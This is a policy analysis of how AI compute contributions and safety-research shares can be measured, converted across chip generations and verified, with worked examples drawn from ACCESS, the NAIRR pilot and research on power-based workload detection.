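ACCESS, a programme that gives US researchers time on academic computers, uses credits instead of a benchmark. One credit is worth about an hour on one CPU core or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. Researchers can obtain credits before choosing a machine, then exchange them for time on it. Each machine's operator sets its exchange rate.

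Jetstream2, a cloud system for researchers, charges one credit an hour for each virtual CPU core, or two on machines with large memories or GPUs. A GPU machine with 32 virtual cores would use 64 credits an hour, so 1.5 million credits would last about 23,400 hours. Jetstream2 also charges researchers for holding a machine that isn't running, at 75% of the normal rate while it is suspended and 50% while it is stopped.

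Caltech's *Rate Structure* counts one GPU-hour as ten CPU core-hours and lists no separate rates for different GPU models. A single rate is easy to administer, but like a plain count of chip-hours, it ignores differences in speed between GPUs.

ACCESS exchange rates also respond to demand. Under ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation*, the operator of an underused machine can offer a temporary discount. This helps fill empty machines, but it means the exchange rate does not measure performance alone. If a pool used similar rates to credit its members' contributions, an operator could increase its apparent contribution by raising the rate for its own machine.

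ACCESS's *Use credits* caps awards at 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for the three smaller project types. Researchers who need more must request time on specific machines, in those machines' own units. Credits work well for researchers who can choose among several machines, but very large jobs usually need guaranteed time on a particular one.

### Gifts to the NAIRR pilot

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot began in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and training. Government agencies and companies contribute to it but state their contributions in different units.

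Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Nvidia pledged $30 million, of which $24 million was for computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot*. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reports that Nvidia's contribution also includes software licences. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised one million H100-hours and expert support, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the NAIRR pilot.

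Voltage Park's gift is the easiest to measure, since a million H100 hours is equivalent to running 114 H100s for a year. Microsoft's would be larger if its credits bought H100 time for less than $20 an hour, which seems likely, but the dollar figure does not show how much larger. The credits could also be spent on different chips, since Microsoft's offer includes A100s.

Government agencies mostly contributed time on existing supercomputers. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* converted the speeds of the first six resources to 16-bit operations and estimated a total of 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 5,000 H100s. This implies about 754 trillion operations per second per H100, probably because CSET used the rating of a slower version of the chip. At the 989 trillion used for the example fleet, the total would be about 3,800 H100s.

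AI researchers had access to far less compute than either figure suggests. CSET multiplied the speed of each machine by the hours the pilot had allocated to AI projects and got 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which all the machines together could perform in less than ten days at full speed. CSET had to leave out 750,000 hours that the pilot had not yet assigned to a specific machine, but including them would not make up the difference.

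### What $10 million in credits buys

A gift stated in dollars can represent very different amounts of computing, depending on which price the donor uses. The following example assumes that a cloud company lists an H100 at $6.00 an hour and spends $1.50 an hour to provide it. The market price is $2.35 an hour, which is what customers paid on one-year contracts in March 2026.

| Price | Per H100-hour | Hours in a $10 million gift | H100s for a full year |
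|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $6.00 | 1.67 million | 190 |
| Market price | $2.35 | 4.26 million | 486 |
| Donor's cost | $1.50 | 6.67 million | 761 |

The company can announce the credits as a $10 million gift, but researchers who spend them at list price receive 1.67 million hours. Renting the same time on the market would cost about $3.9 million, and providing it costs the company $2.5 million.

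The cost to the company may be even lower if the chips would otherwise have been idle. An H100 and its portion of a server need about 1,275 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. The whole gift would then add about $170,000 to the company's electricity bill. But if customers were waiting for those chips, the company would give up $3.9 million in rental income.

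Prices inside a university can also be far from market rents. Caltech charges its researchers between half a cent and 1.4 cents per computing unit, which comes to 5 to 14 cents per GPU-hour. A contribution valued at these rates would look very small in dollars.

A pool can avoid most of this difficulty by recording chip types and hours instead of dollars. If it has to use dollars, the market price seems fairest, because that is what the other members would have to pay to replace the gift. The pool should also record the price at which researchers can spend the credits, since a donor could otherwise reduce its contribution by raising that price after making the promise.

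### Nominal and usable contributions

Even a contribution measured in hours may overstate how much computing researchers can use. Summit, a government supercomputer, made up 87.5% of the NAIRR pilot's initial computing speed, but its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. Without Summit, CSET's total of 5,000 H100s would have fallen to about 625. A pool should therefore count machines and expiring credits only for the period when they are available.

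Donors also restrict who can use their machines and for what. Summit accepted only projects expected to need at least a fifth of the machine, which excluded most small experiments. FedScoop reports that some companies limited their NAIRR contributions to specific uses. In ACCESS, an operator can refuse an exchange if its machine is too busy or unsuitable for the work. Researchers receive only half their credits at first and must submit a progress report to get the rest.

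Low-priority time deserves less credit if the donor can interrupt jobs. Universities in the ACCESS programme have proposed a separate, lower exchange rate for such time. An AI pool could calculate the discount by recording how much work researchers lose to interruptions. For example, if interruptions destroyed a fifth of their work, each donated hour would count as 0.8 hours.

Some compute is also lost because of where machines are located. Smirnova and colleagues ask what would happen if one centre had the data for a job and another had the GPUs. Distance does not always make a machine unusable, since ALICE has run jobs in the United States that read their data over the network from CERN. An AI laboratory might also refuse to send an unreleased model to a competitor's data centre, so chips there would be useless for the laboratory's most sensitive research.

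Staff support can be worth more than additional chips. On the regular grid, ATLAS jobs spent over 85% of their time calculating, but the share was only 67% on supercomputers that accepted all types of job and 61% on those that accepted only certain types. If engineers raised the 61% to 85%, those supercomputers would do 39% more work. A pool should list support separately, because it is too different from chip time to include in the same total.

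### A pool with three members

Suppose three companies agree to supply compute for safety research, each contributing at least 30% of the total. They do not say how they will value their contributions. The example laboratory provides 500 of its A100s for a year. A cloud company gives $10 million in credits, which buy H100 time at the company's list price of $6.00 an hour. A third company provides a rack of 72 GB200s for a year.

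The table values these contributions by list price and by rated speed. The assumed list prices are $3.00 an hour for an A100 and $10.00 an hour for a GB200.

| Member | Chip-hours | Value at list price | Share by list price | H100e-hours | Share by rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example laboratory | 4.38 million | $13.1 million | 45% | 1.38 million | 29.7% |
| Cloud company | 1.67 million | $10.0 million | 34% | 1.67 million | 35.9% |
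| GB200 owner | 0.63 million | $6.3 million | 21% | 1.60 million | 34.4% |

The GB200 owner has kept its promise if contributions are measured by rated speed, but not if they are measured by list price. The laboratory is the largest contributor by list price but falls just short by rated speed.

The result changes again if the pool counts only the hours that researchers use. Suppose they keep the A100s and GB200s busy all year but let a quarter of the cloud credits expire. The cloud company's contribution falls to 1.25 million H100e-hours, or 29.6% of the total, so it is now the only member below 30%. The laboratory's share rises to 32.7%, although its contribution has not changed.

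The LHC grid avoids this last problem because its members pledge fixed amounts. If each company had promised 1.3 million H100e-hours instead of 30% of the total, the laboratory and the GB200 owner would have kept their promises whether or not researchers spent the cloud credits, and only the cloud company's result would depend on that spending. The agreement would still have to specify who bears the loss when credits go unspent, which should depend on whether the company had made the time available on reasonable terms.

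## How conversion factors change over hardware generations

The three companies in the pool example promised compute for a single year. A longer promise is harder to measure because of drift, which is change over time in what a fixed unit or conversion factor stands for. Chip-hours drift quickly because companies keep buying faster chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total rated speed of the TPUs shipped doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% faster than one quarter earlier.

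Converting chip-hours to H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips, but not for changes in the number format behind the ratings, the software the chips run, the number of chips that still work, or the algorithms that determine how much a model can do with each operation.

### New number formats

*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) defined an H100-equivalent (H100e) by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI, its publisher, now defines it by 8-bit speed. The change makes no difference to an A100 or a GB200, because both double their speed at 8 bits, as the H100 does. But the conversion factor halves for a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits. If such a chip performs 500 trillion operations per second, its factor falls from 0.51 to 0.25, and the reported capacity of a company with 10,000 of them would drop from about 5,100 to 2,500 H100e.

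Moving to 4 bits could have a larger effect. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, whereas the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e at 8 bits, it would count as about 7.6 in a unit based on each chip's fastest format.

Assuming no exports of AI chips to China and no smuggling, IFP estimated that the United States would have 21 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips ran in 8-bit, and 49 times as much if the same number of chips ran in 4-bit. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company whose training of large models benefited from the faster 4-bit arithmetic, although some were exploring it for inference. The appropriate format for the conversion factor therefore depends on what developers have learned to do with their chips, and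 a company that learns to use a new format before others has a reason to ask for it sooner.

### Faster software

A chip's rated speed stays the same after its release, but its measured speed usually improves as engineers write better software for it. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that improvements to one Nvidia software library made GB200s up to five times as fast within four months on work that needs quick responses. This appears to be Nvidia's own claim, and "up to" means most users probably gained less. Independent, repeated tests of one chip would be better evidence.

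Even so, a gain of this size would change the result for the example fleet. With SemiAnalysis' lowest factor for a GB200, 20 H100s, the safety share was at most 4.5%. If the GB200's software had been five times slower and the H100's the same, the factor would have been 4 and the maximum share 16.7%. Two auditors who tested the same chips a few months apart could get results this different without either making a mistake.

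Engineers probably spend most of their effort on the newest chips, so the measured factors of old chips will tend to fall. Software for new chips can also have a lot of room to improve. For example, if engineers closed the gap between a GB300's actual output on Kimi K3 and the estimate from Epoch AI's inference index, the chip's measured output would roughly double while its score on the index stayed the same.

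An agreement can keep the factors stable by requiring every test to use the same software version, but the factors become less accurate as operators install newer software. For a promised share, it seems better to test every type of chip on the same date with current software, because the auditor only needs to know how the chips compare at that time. Under a fixed quota of tokens per second, however, a company whose chips became five times as fast could take back four-fifths of them and still keep its promise.

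### Failures and retirement

Epoch AI had to subtract failed chips when it estimated the total computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips. There is little evidence on how long chips last. In a cluster of 18,688 Titan GPUs observed for six years, each GPU failed about once every 2.9 years on average. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per GPU every nine years. Operators can repair some of these faults, so chips may last longer than the average time between failures in either cluster.

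Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It also tried averages of three and nine years, which gave totals of about 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 operations per second. The three-year total is about a quarter lower than the nine-year total.

Failures have a limited effect on the industry's total because most chips are new. A research team that depends on one batch of old chips is much more exposed. Suppose the example laboratory's 10,000 A100s are all four years old and their lifespans follow a normal distribution. The table shows how many would still work under two of Epoch AI's assumptions.

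| Age of the A100s | Working chips, average life of 5 years | Working chips, average life of 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 years | 6,700 | 9,960 |
| 6 years | 3,400 | 9,800 |

If the older chips lasted five years on average, the safety share in H100e would fall from 8.2% to 2.9% in two years, even if all the newer chips kept working and the laboratory bought no more. An auditor who relied on the original inventory would miss this. A promise about capacity should therefore count only working chips and specify whether the laboratory must replace those that fail.

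Companies also retire working chips or move them to less demanding jobs. IFP found that leading developers had used each recent generation of chips for roughly four years on average to train their most advanced models. It expects that period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three years. A company might then give safety researchers old chips that are no longer useful for studying the newest models.

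### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train and run models of a given ability with fewer operations. This increases what both an A100 and an H100 can achieve, without changing how many A100s equal an H100.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold per year. These figures overstate the contribution of algorithms, because cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. They also describe inference, and training may improve at a different rate. In its analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI argues that both are improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly.

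Differences in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compound over the life of a promise. If better algorithms halved the operations needed for a task each year, the same compute would achieve 16 times as much after four years. With a threefold yearly gain it would achieve 81 times as much, and with a ninefold gain more than 6,500 times.

### A share fixed at one date

A fixed quantity of compute also becomes a smaller part of the total as companies add chips. Epoch AI estimates that the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the A100 provided 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia chips at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. That generation's total computing power rose by about a tenth over those two years, but its share fell because companies installed so many H100s.

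The same thing happens to a promise that fixes a share at one date, as OpenAI's did with the words "secured to date". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If a company with the same growth had set aside 20% of its compute at the end of 2023, or 20,600 H100e, and never added to it, that amount would be about 1.2% of its compute by the end of 2025.

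| Date | Total compute, H100e | Reserved share | Total power, gigawatts | Reserved share by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 0.2 | 20% |
| End of 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 6.7% |
| End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 1.9 | 2.1% |

The share also depends on which activities the denominator includes. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025, so the same 20,600 H100e would be about 2.4% of the compute used for research and development alone.

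This is an illustration and does not show what OpenAI owed. OpenAI made its pledge about six months before the starting date used here, when it probably had fewer chips in operation. It is also unclear what "secured" means.

Growth also does not explain the 1 to 2% share that Farrow and Marantz's sources gave for the Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year. If OpenAI's compute grew smoothly during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e at mid-year, and 20,600 H100e would still have been about 10% of that.

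Growth makes it much easier to keep a promise late. A fifth of the end-2023 stock, used for four years, comes to 82,400 H100e-years. A fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could supply that in about 17 days. A company that could choose when to deliver would therefore have a strong reason to wait.

OpenAI's growth was unusually fast, but other companies would have the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a company's compute tripled every year, a fixed amount equal to 20% of its compute at the start would be 0.25% of its compute after four years. In general, if compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed amount that starts as a share *s* of the total falls to a share of *s* ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years.

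With a fixed quantity, researchers know how much compute they will have. A company that has promised to fund one project might also fairly say that growing demand for its chatbots doesn't increase what it owes. But experiments on the newest models usually need more compute as those models grow, so a fixed quantity supports fewer experiments each year.

### Four ways to handle drift

The parties to a long-term agreement could keep the same reference chip and number format throughout. An H100e would then always mean the same speed, so reports from different years would be directly comparable. This works well for rated speed as long as manufacturers publish 8-bit ratings. It works less well for measured performance, because H100s would have to run every new test. Someone would need to keep them working and their software up to date, and the newest AI models might not fit in their memory.

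Alternatively, they could rebase the unit by switching to a new reference chip or a new measure on dates set in advance. Changing only the reference chip is harmless. If the GB200 replaced the H100, an auditor would divide every factor in the example fleet by 2.53, and the safety share would still be 8.2%. A company that had promised 10,000 H100e would owe 3,950 GB200-equivalents, which is the same amount of compute. Changing the number format or the test is riskier because it changes the chips' relative values, so some companies will gain and others will lose.

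Linking reduces the disruption from such a change. For an overlap period of perhaps six months, the parties measure every chip in both units. They work out how many new units equal one old unit and multiply outstanding promises by that number, much as statisticians chain price indices. That number depends on which chips they compare. When the LHC grid adopted HEPscore23, for example, it set the old and new scores equal on a single reference server, which favoured centres with old processors.

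Epoch AI has a similar problem with its capabilities index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks and has to stay comparable as old ones become too easy. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the scale scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI plans to try to keep these scores as it adds benchmarks. A compute unit needs only one fixed point, because a company with no chips has zero compute in any unit. Fixing the values of two chips would also fix the ratio between them, which a new test may be meant to correct.

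A fourth option is to promise a share of current compute and measure both the share and the total with current factors. The obligation then grows with the company's total compute, and any change that affects all chips equally cancels out. However, the obligation can grow faster than anyone can use the compute. In the illustration based on OpenAI, 20% of current compute would have risen from 20,600 to about 349,000 H100e in two years, and a research team could hardly expand its work 17-fold in that time. The obligation would also shrink if the company sold chips or ended a rental.

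For a promised share, a percentage of current compute with a fixed minimum in H100e seems the best of these options. The company could phase in increases over a year or two so that researchers have time to prepare. A pool with fixed quotas cannot use a percentage, so it needs rules for rebasing and linking. Its quotas should also be reviewed regularly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a quota fixed in H100e shrinks by about 60% a year relative to new supply.

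### A worked rebasing

Suppose two companies each promise to supply a pool with 10,000 H100e a year for research on AI agents. One provides 10,000 H200s, which count as 1 each by rated speed. The other provides 4,000 GB300s, which count as 2.53 each, or 10,120 in total.

After a year, the pool switches to Epoch AI's inference index because it better reflects what agents need. The new unit is the capacity of one H200, and a GB300 counts as 8 units. The first company's chips are now worth 10,000 units and the second's 32,000. The quotas depend on how the pool links the two units.

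| Link | Multiplier for the old quota | New quota | H200 owner supplies | GB300 owner supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through one chip, the H200 | 1 | 10,000 each | 100% of its quota | 320% |
| Through the pool's total (42,000 ÷ 20,120) | 2.09 | 20,900 each | 48% | 153% |
| Through each company's own chips | 1 for the H200 owner, 3.16 for the GB300 owner | 10,000 and 31,600 | 100% | 101% |

If the indexes were linked through the H200, the GB300 owner could withdraw 2,750 of its 4,000 chips without breaking its promise, and the pool would lose more than half its capacity as measured by the index. Linking through the pool's total would keep the combined quota close to what the pool already has, but it would put the H200 owner in breach because of a test that did not exist when it made its promise. Linking through each company's own chips would not change either company's compliance. It would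 also give the GB300 owner a quota more than three times as large as the H200 owner's, so this method is better suited to the remaining years of an existing promise than to a new one.

A company can benefit from a rebasing if it knows the date and can choose when to deliver. Suppose each company owes 20,000 units over two years, and the pool rebases after the first year, linking the old and new units through the H200. If the GB300 owner delivers half of its obligation each year, it needs about 3,950 chips in the first year and 1,250 in the second, for a total of 5,200 chip-years. If it delivers everything in the second year, it needs 2,500 chip-years.

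The H200 owner would have the opposite incentive, to deliver early, if the pool linked the units through its total and applied the multiplier to whatever was still owed. Delivering half in each year would take 10,000 chip-years before the change and 20,900 after it. Delivering everything in the first year would take only 20,000 chip-years, if the company could obtain enough H200s.

According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI's model gives Nvidia's next-generation VR200 about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300, which makes it worth 17.6 H200s. A company that could wait for VR200s would need only about 570 for a year to supply 10,000 units, so it might also argue for a rebasing date shortly after Nvidia delivers its chips.

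The pool can remove much of this advantage by giving each company a separate quota for each year, with no carrying over. It should also fix the rebasing dates and the linking method in the original agreement, before anyone knows which chips a future test will favour. The overlap measurements should cover the chips that members were supplying before the pool chose the new test. Otherwise a company could bring in a few chips just to influence the link.

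### Whether to adjust for better algorithms

An agreement could also correct for algorithmic progress. It would multiply the operations a company performs by an estimate of how much more each operation now achieves:

effective compute = operations × *a*^*t*,

where *a* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *t* is the number of years since the agreement began. Operations measure what goes into research, while effective compute is an attempt to measure the effect.

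The case for adjusting is strongest for caps and legal thresholds set as an absolute number of operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then four years later a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with about 1.2 × 10^23. A cap on capabilities research would weaken in the same way, so if its purpose is to limit what a company can build, the number of operations it allows has to fall.

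The adjustment usually makes no difference to a promised share. If safety researchers and everyone else use the same improved methods, the multiplier cancels out of the numerator and denominator. The adjustment could matter if most of the improvements helped commercial work, but an auditor would then need separate estimates for different kinds of research.

Adjusting a fixed contribution for algorithmic progress could make the promise nearly worthless. Suppose a company promises what 10,000 H100e can do with the algorithms of the starting year. After a year, it could reduce its contribution to about 1,100 H100e using the low end of Epoch AI's range for how fast the cost of inference falls, or to 11 using the high end. Companies would argue for a high estimate if they owed a contribution and a low one if they were under a cap. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute, because developers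 keep many of their best methods secret.

Letting a company give researchers fewer chips because algorithms have improved also raises a problem of fairness. When a company gives away 10,000 H100s, it gives up the chance to use them itself, and that sacrifice grows as better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. Some safety research also benefits little from greater efficiency. A team that has to test the largest current model needs enough chips to run it, even if a much smaller model can now do what last year's largest did.

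The opposing argument is that a company can keep a promise measured in inputs without achieving the promise's purpose. A laboratory might give safety researchers exactly 20% of its computing operations every year but share its most efficient training methods only with its product teams. The researchers would then fall behind even though their measured share never changed. An agreement can address this more directly by requiring the laboratory to give them access to the same software and methods as its other teams.

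It therefore seems best to measure shares and contributions by inputs, without adjusting for algorithms. An absolute cap needs an adjustment, but a review at set dates is safer than an automatic formula because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. Reviewers could ask the company to train a model to the same test score each year and record the operations required. If these fell from 10^22 to 4 × 10^21, the company's methods would have become 2.5 times as efficient on that task, and the reviewers could lower the cap accordingly. The company might withhold its best methods during the test to make its progress look slower, so the reviewers would also need to compare the test run with its ordinary training runs.

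## Verifying use without relying on the operator's word

Every conversion factor multiplies a reported number of chips or hours. A company could exaggerate its safety share by misreporting its hours, even if the factors are correct, so an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the company. Outsiders can already estimate a company's total compute, but to check what the chips did, they would need sensors, repeat runs or special hardware, most of which are still experimental.

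### Two estimates of OpenAI's compute

Epoch AI compared its estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power with a second set based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The table shows the results in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Date | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
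| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The central estimates for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. A wrong rental price would affect only the spending estimate, and a misreading of OpenAI's gigawatts would affect only the power estimate. For example, Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other building overheads. If it does, the power estimate would be just over 1 million H100e, below the spending estimate's entire interval. The spending estimate is therefore some evidence against that reading.

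Either estimate could be off by more than the 6% that separates them. Both intervals are so wide that the central values could easily have been further apart. The two methods could also miss the same chips, since both probably leave out those on which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for that date, whereas the spending estimate requires inferring a year-end rate from annual totals. The two estimates are consistent because their intervals overlap, but the gap is large enough to change a compliance verdict. If a company with these two estimates had given its safety researchers 90,000 H100e, their share would be 23% under the power estimate and 18% under the spending estimate.

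Outside estimates can therefore expose a badly wrong total. If a company of OpenAI's size claimed to have only 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, that figure would fall below both intervals. The estimates cannot show how the company divided its compute.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how governments could check each other's use of AI chips. Rival governments have more resources for cheating than a company has, so some of these methods are stricter than a voluntary promise needs. Their version of compute accounting has four main steps:

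1. Establish which chips exist and where they are.
2. Measure how much the chips were used in total, with instruments the verifier trusts.
3. Check the declared workloads by running samples of them again.
4. Subtract the verified work from the total, and judge whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation.

The first step needs the least new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. TSMC, the largest, makes about 90% of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could also check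 a chip's approximate location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in known places, but this requires better protection against tampering.

When a laboratory promises a share of its compute, an accurate chip count prevents an understated total from inflating that share. If the example laboratory left 3,000 of its GB200s out of its declaration, its declared total would fall from 38,450 to 30,860 H100e, and its safety share would appear to rise from 8.2% to 10.2%.

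### Three ways to measure total use

The second step is harder because no external sensor counts operations directly. Baker and colleagues describe three options.

Option A counts the hours when chips are active, for example with an electricity meter on each server. It then assumes that the operator ran its declared workloads efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization).

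Option B uses sensors to estimate how many operations the chips performed. The verifier compares this estimate with the declared number of operations, with an allowance for recomputation. Option C counts active chip-hours, as option A does, but treats an hour as explained only if the sensor readings match the pattern that a verified workload should produce.

Option A depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. The example laboratory's training run took 9 million H100-hours and needed 9.6 × 10^24 operations, excluding recomputation, so its true utilization was 30%.

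| Assumed utilization | H100-hours the run explains | Hours left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 million | none |
| 30% | 9 million | none |
| 50% | 5.4 million | 40% |
| 90% | 3 million | 67% |

If the verifier assumed 1% utilization, the declared run would account for 30 times as many hours as the chips worked, and the laboratory could hide almost anything. At 90%, an honest laboratory would seem to be hiding two-thirds of its compute. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the highest utilization achievable in practice for each kind of work. The verifier could then help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This should be easier for training, where about 50% is already common, than for work whose utilization varies more.

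With Option B, the verifier doesn't have to guess the utilization but does have to allow for the right amount of recomputation. In the example run, the chips performed 1.28 × 10^25 operations. If the verifier allowed for no recomputation, a quarter of these operations would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues consider the option easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

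### What a power meter can rule out

The usual sensor for option B is a power meter, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the numbers the chip is multiplying, where it stores them and its voltage. The same energy reading could therefore come from a few operations that each used a lot of energy or many that each used little.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most undeclared work that a power reading cannot exclude. The answer is the smaller of two limits:

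energy limit = (declared operations × range of honest energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

capacity limit = time the declared work leaves free × peak speed.

Suppose declared work takes up 40% of a machine's capacity, and an honest operation could use anywhere from 1 to 1.6 units of energy. The meter then leaves 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 units in doubt. If an undeclared operation could use as little as 0.8 units, the energy limit is 0.24 ÷ 0.8, or 30% of the machine's capacity, before allowing for uncertainty about overheads. The capacity limit is at least 60%, so the lower energy limit applies.

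Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case limit on hidden work of 116% of the machine's capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and undeclared work might use a faster one. It may overstate the problem because they set each unknown to its worst value independently. But they also found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

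The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and control, including the ability to re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. This result assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to check a promised share, but it can be useful when combined with other methods.

A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's energy use, but the verifier then has to subtract the energy used by cooling, networking and other equipment, which introduces error. Meters on individual chips avoid most of that error, but they may require changes to the server's design.

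### Recognising the work from outside

For option C, the verifier has to recognise work from its physical effects. Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly by trying to distinguish training from other work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall, but between 43% and 87% of the time on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator controls the chips, so the readings are reliable only if secure hardware prevents the operator from altering them.

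An external sensor avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses a public dataset of 930 ordinary and 680 adversarial five-second recordings of the current flowing into an H200 (dataset description, 2026). A classifier that learned from such recordings identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar model families, but some attempts to disguise the workload reduced its accuracy considerably.

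In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded the current into an H200 GPU while it was idle or doing permitted inference, then used a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

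That false-alarm rate is excellent for one chip but too high for a fleet. If the same rate held, separate monitors on each of the example laboratory's 30,000 chips would send the verifier about 3,400 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should produce.

The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of them, the monitor raised constant alarms, so the mistake was obvious. But corrupt recordings could cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these faults but not all. The experiment used a small model on one chip and disguises that did not adapt to the detector, so its detection rates may not carry over to a large laboratory.

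A verifier might instead put one power meter on an entire facility. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the facility's power draw rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

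Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested defeated the detector. Even with that disguise, at least 87% of runs were detectable over a full day, and in small-scale training it required 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. However, the facility data came from a model, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

Scher and Thiergart propose restricting the chips instead of trying to identify what they are computing. A group of perhaps 128 chips could have fast internal links but very slow links to everything outside. The slow links would be enough for serving text to users but not for joining a large training run. An inspector could check the links without seeing any code. This restriction would suit a cap on training, but it would also make the chips useless for safety experiments that need thousands of them.

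None of these tests tried to distinguish safety research from other research, so sensors leave the same gap as a cloud provider's records.

### Running samples again

In the third step, the operator gives the verifier the code, data and saved results of its declared workloads. The verifier reruns randomly selected segments and checks whether the results match the saved ones. This is much stronger evidence of what a workload did than a power reading.

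The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the work. Suppose it divides the example training run into 10,000 equal segments, and the laboratory never ran 2% of them. If the verifier can recognise a false segment, repeating 150 random segments gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95. This would take 135,000 H100-hours, or about 185 H100s running for a month.

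A matching result shows that the program produces the declared output, but not that it needed all its operations. An operator that has promised a share of its compute to safety could therefore raise the measured share with wasteful or repeated safety work. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for near-duplicate workloads and examining the code for calculations that have no effect on the result. They regard the second check as especially difficult.

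Re-running also exposes a company's most valuable secrets, including its models and training methods. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the work in a small trusted cluster, where the verifier would supply and secure the chips and the operator would control what information left the building. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that rival states both trust "a tall order". A company and its auditor might need less, such as an isolated room at the company's own data centre.

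Some recent chips support confidential computing, another way to protect secrets. It lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tested it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some governments could probably break the technology.

### Receipts from the hardware

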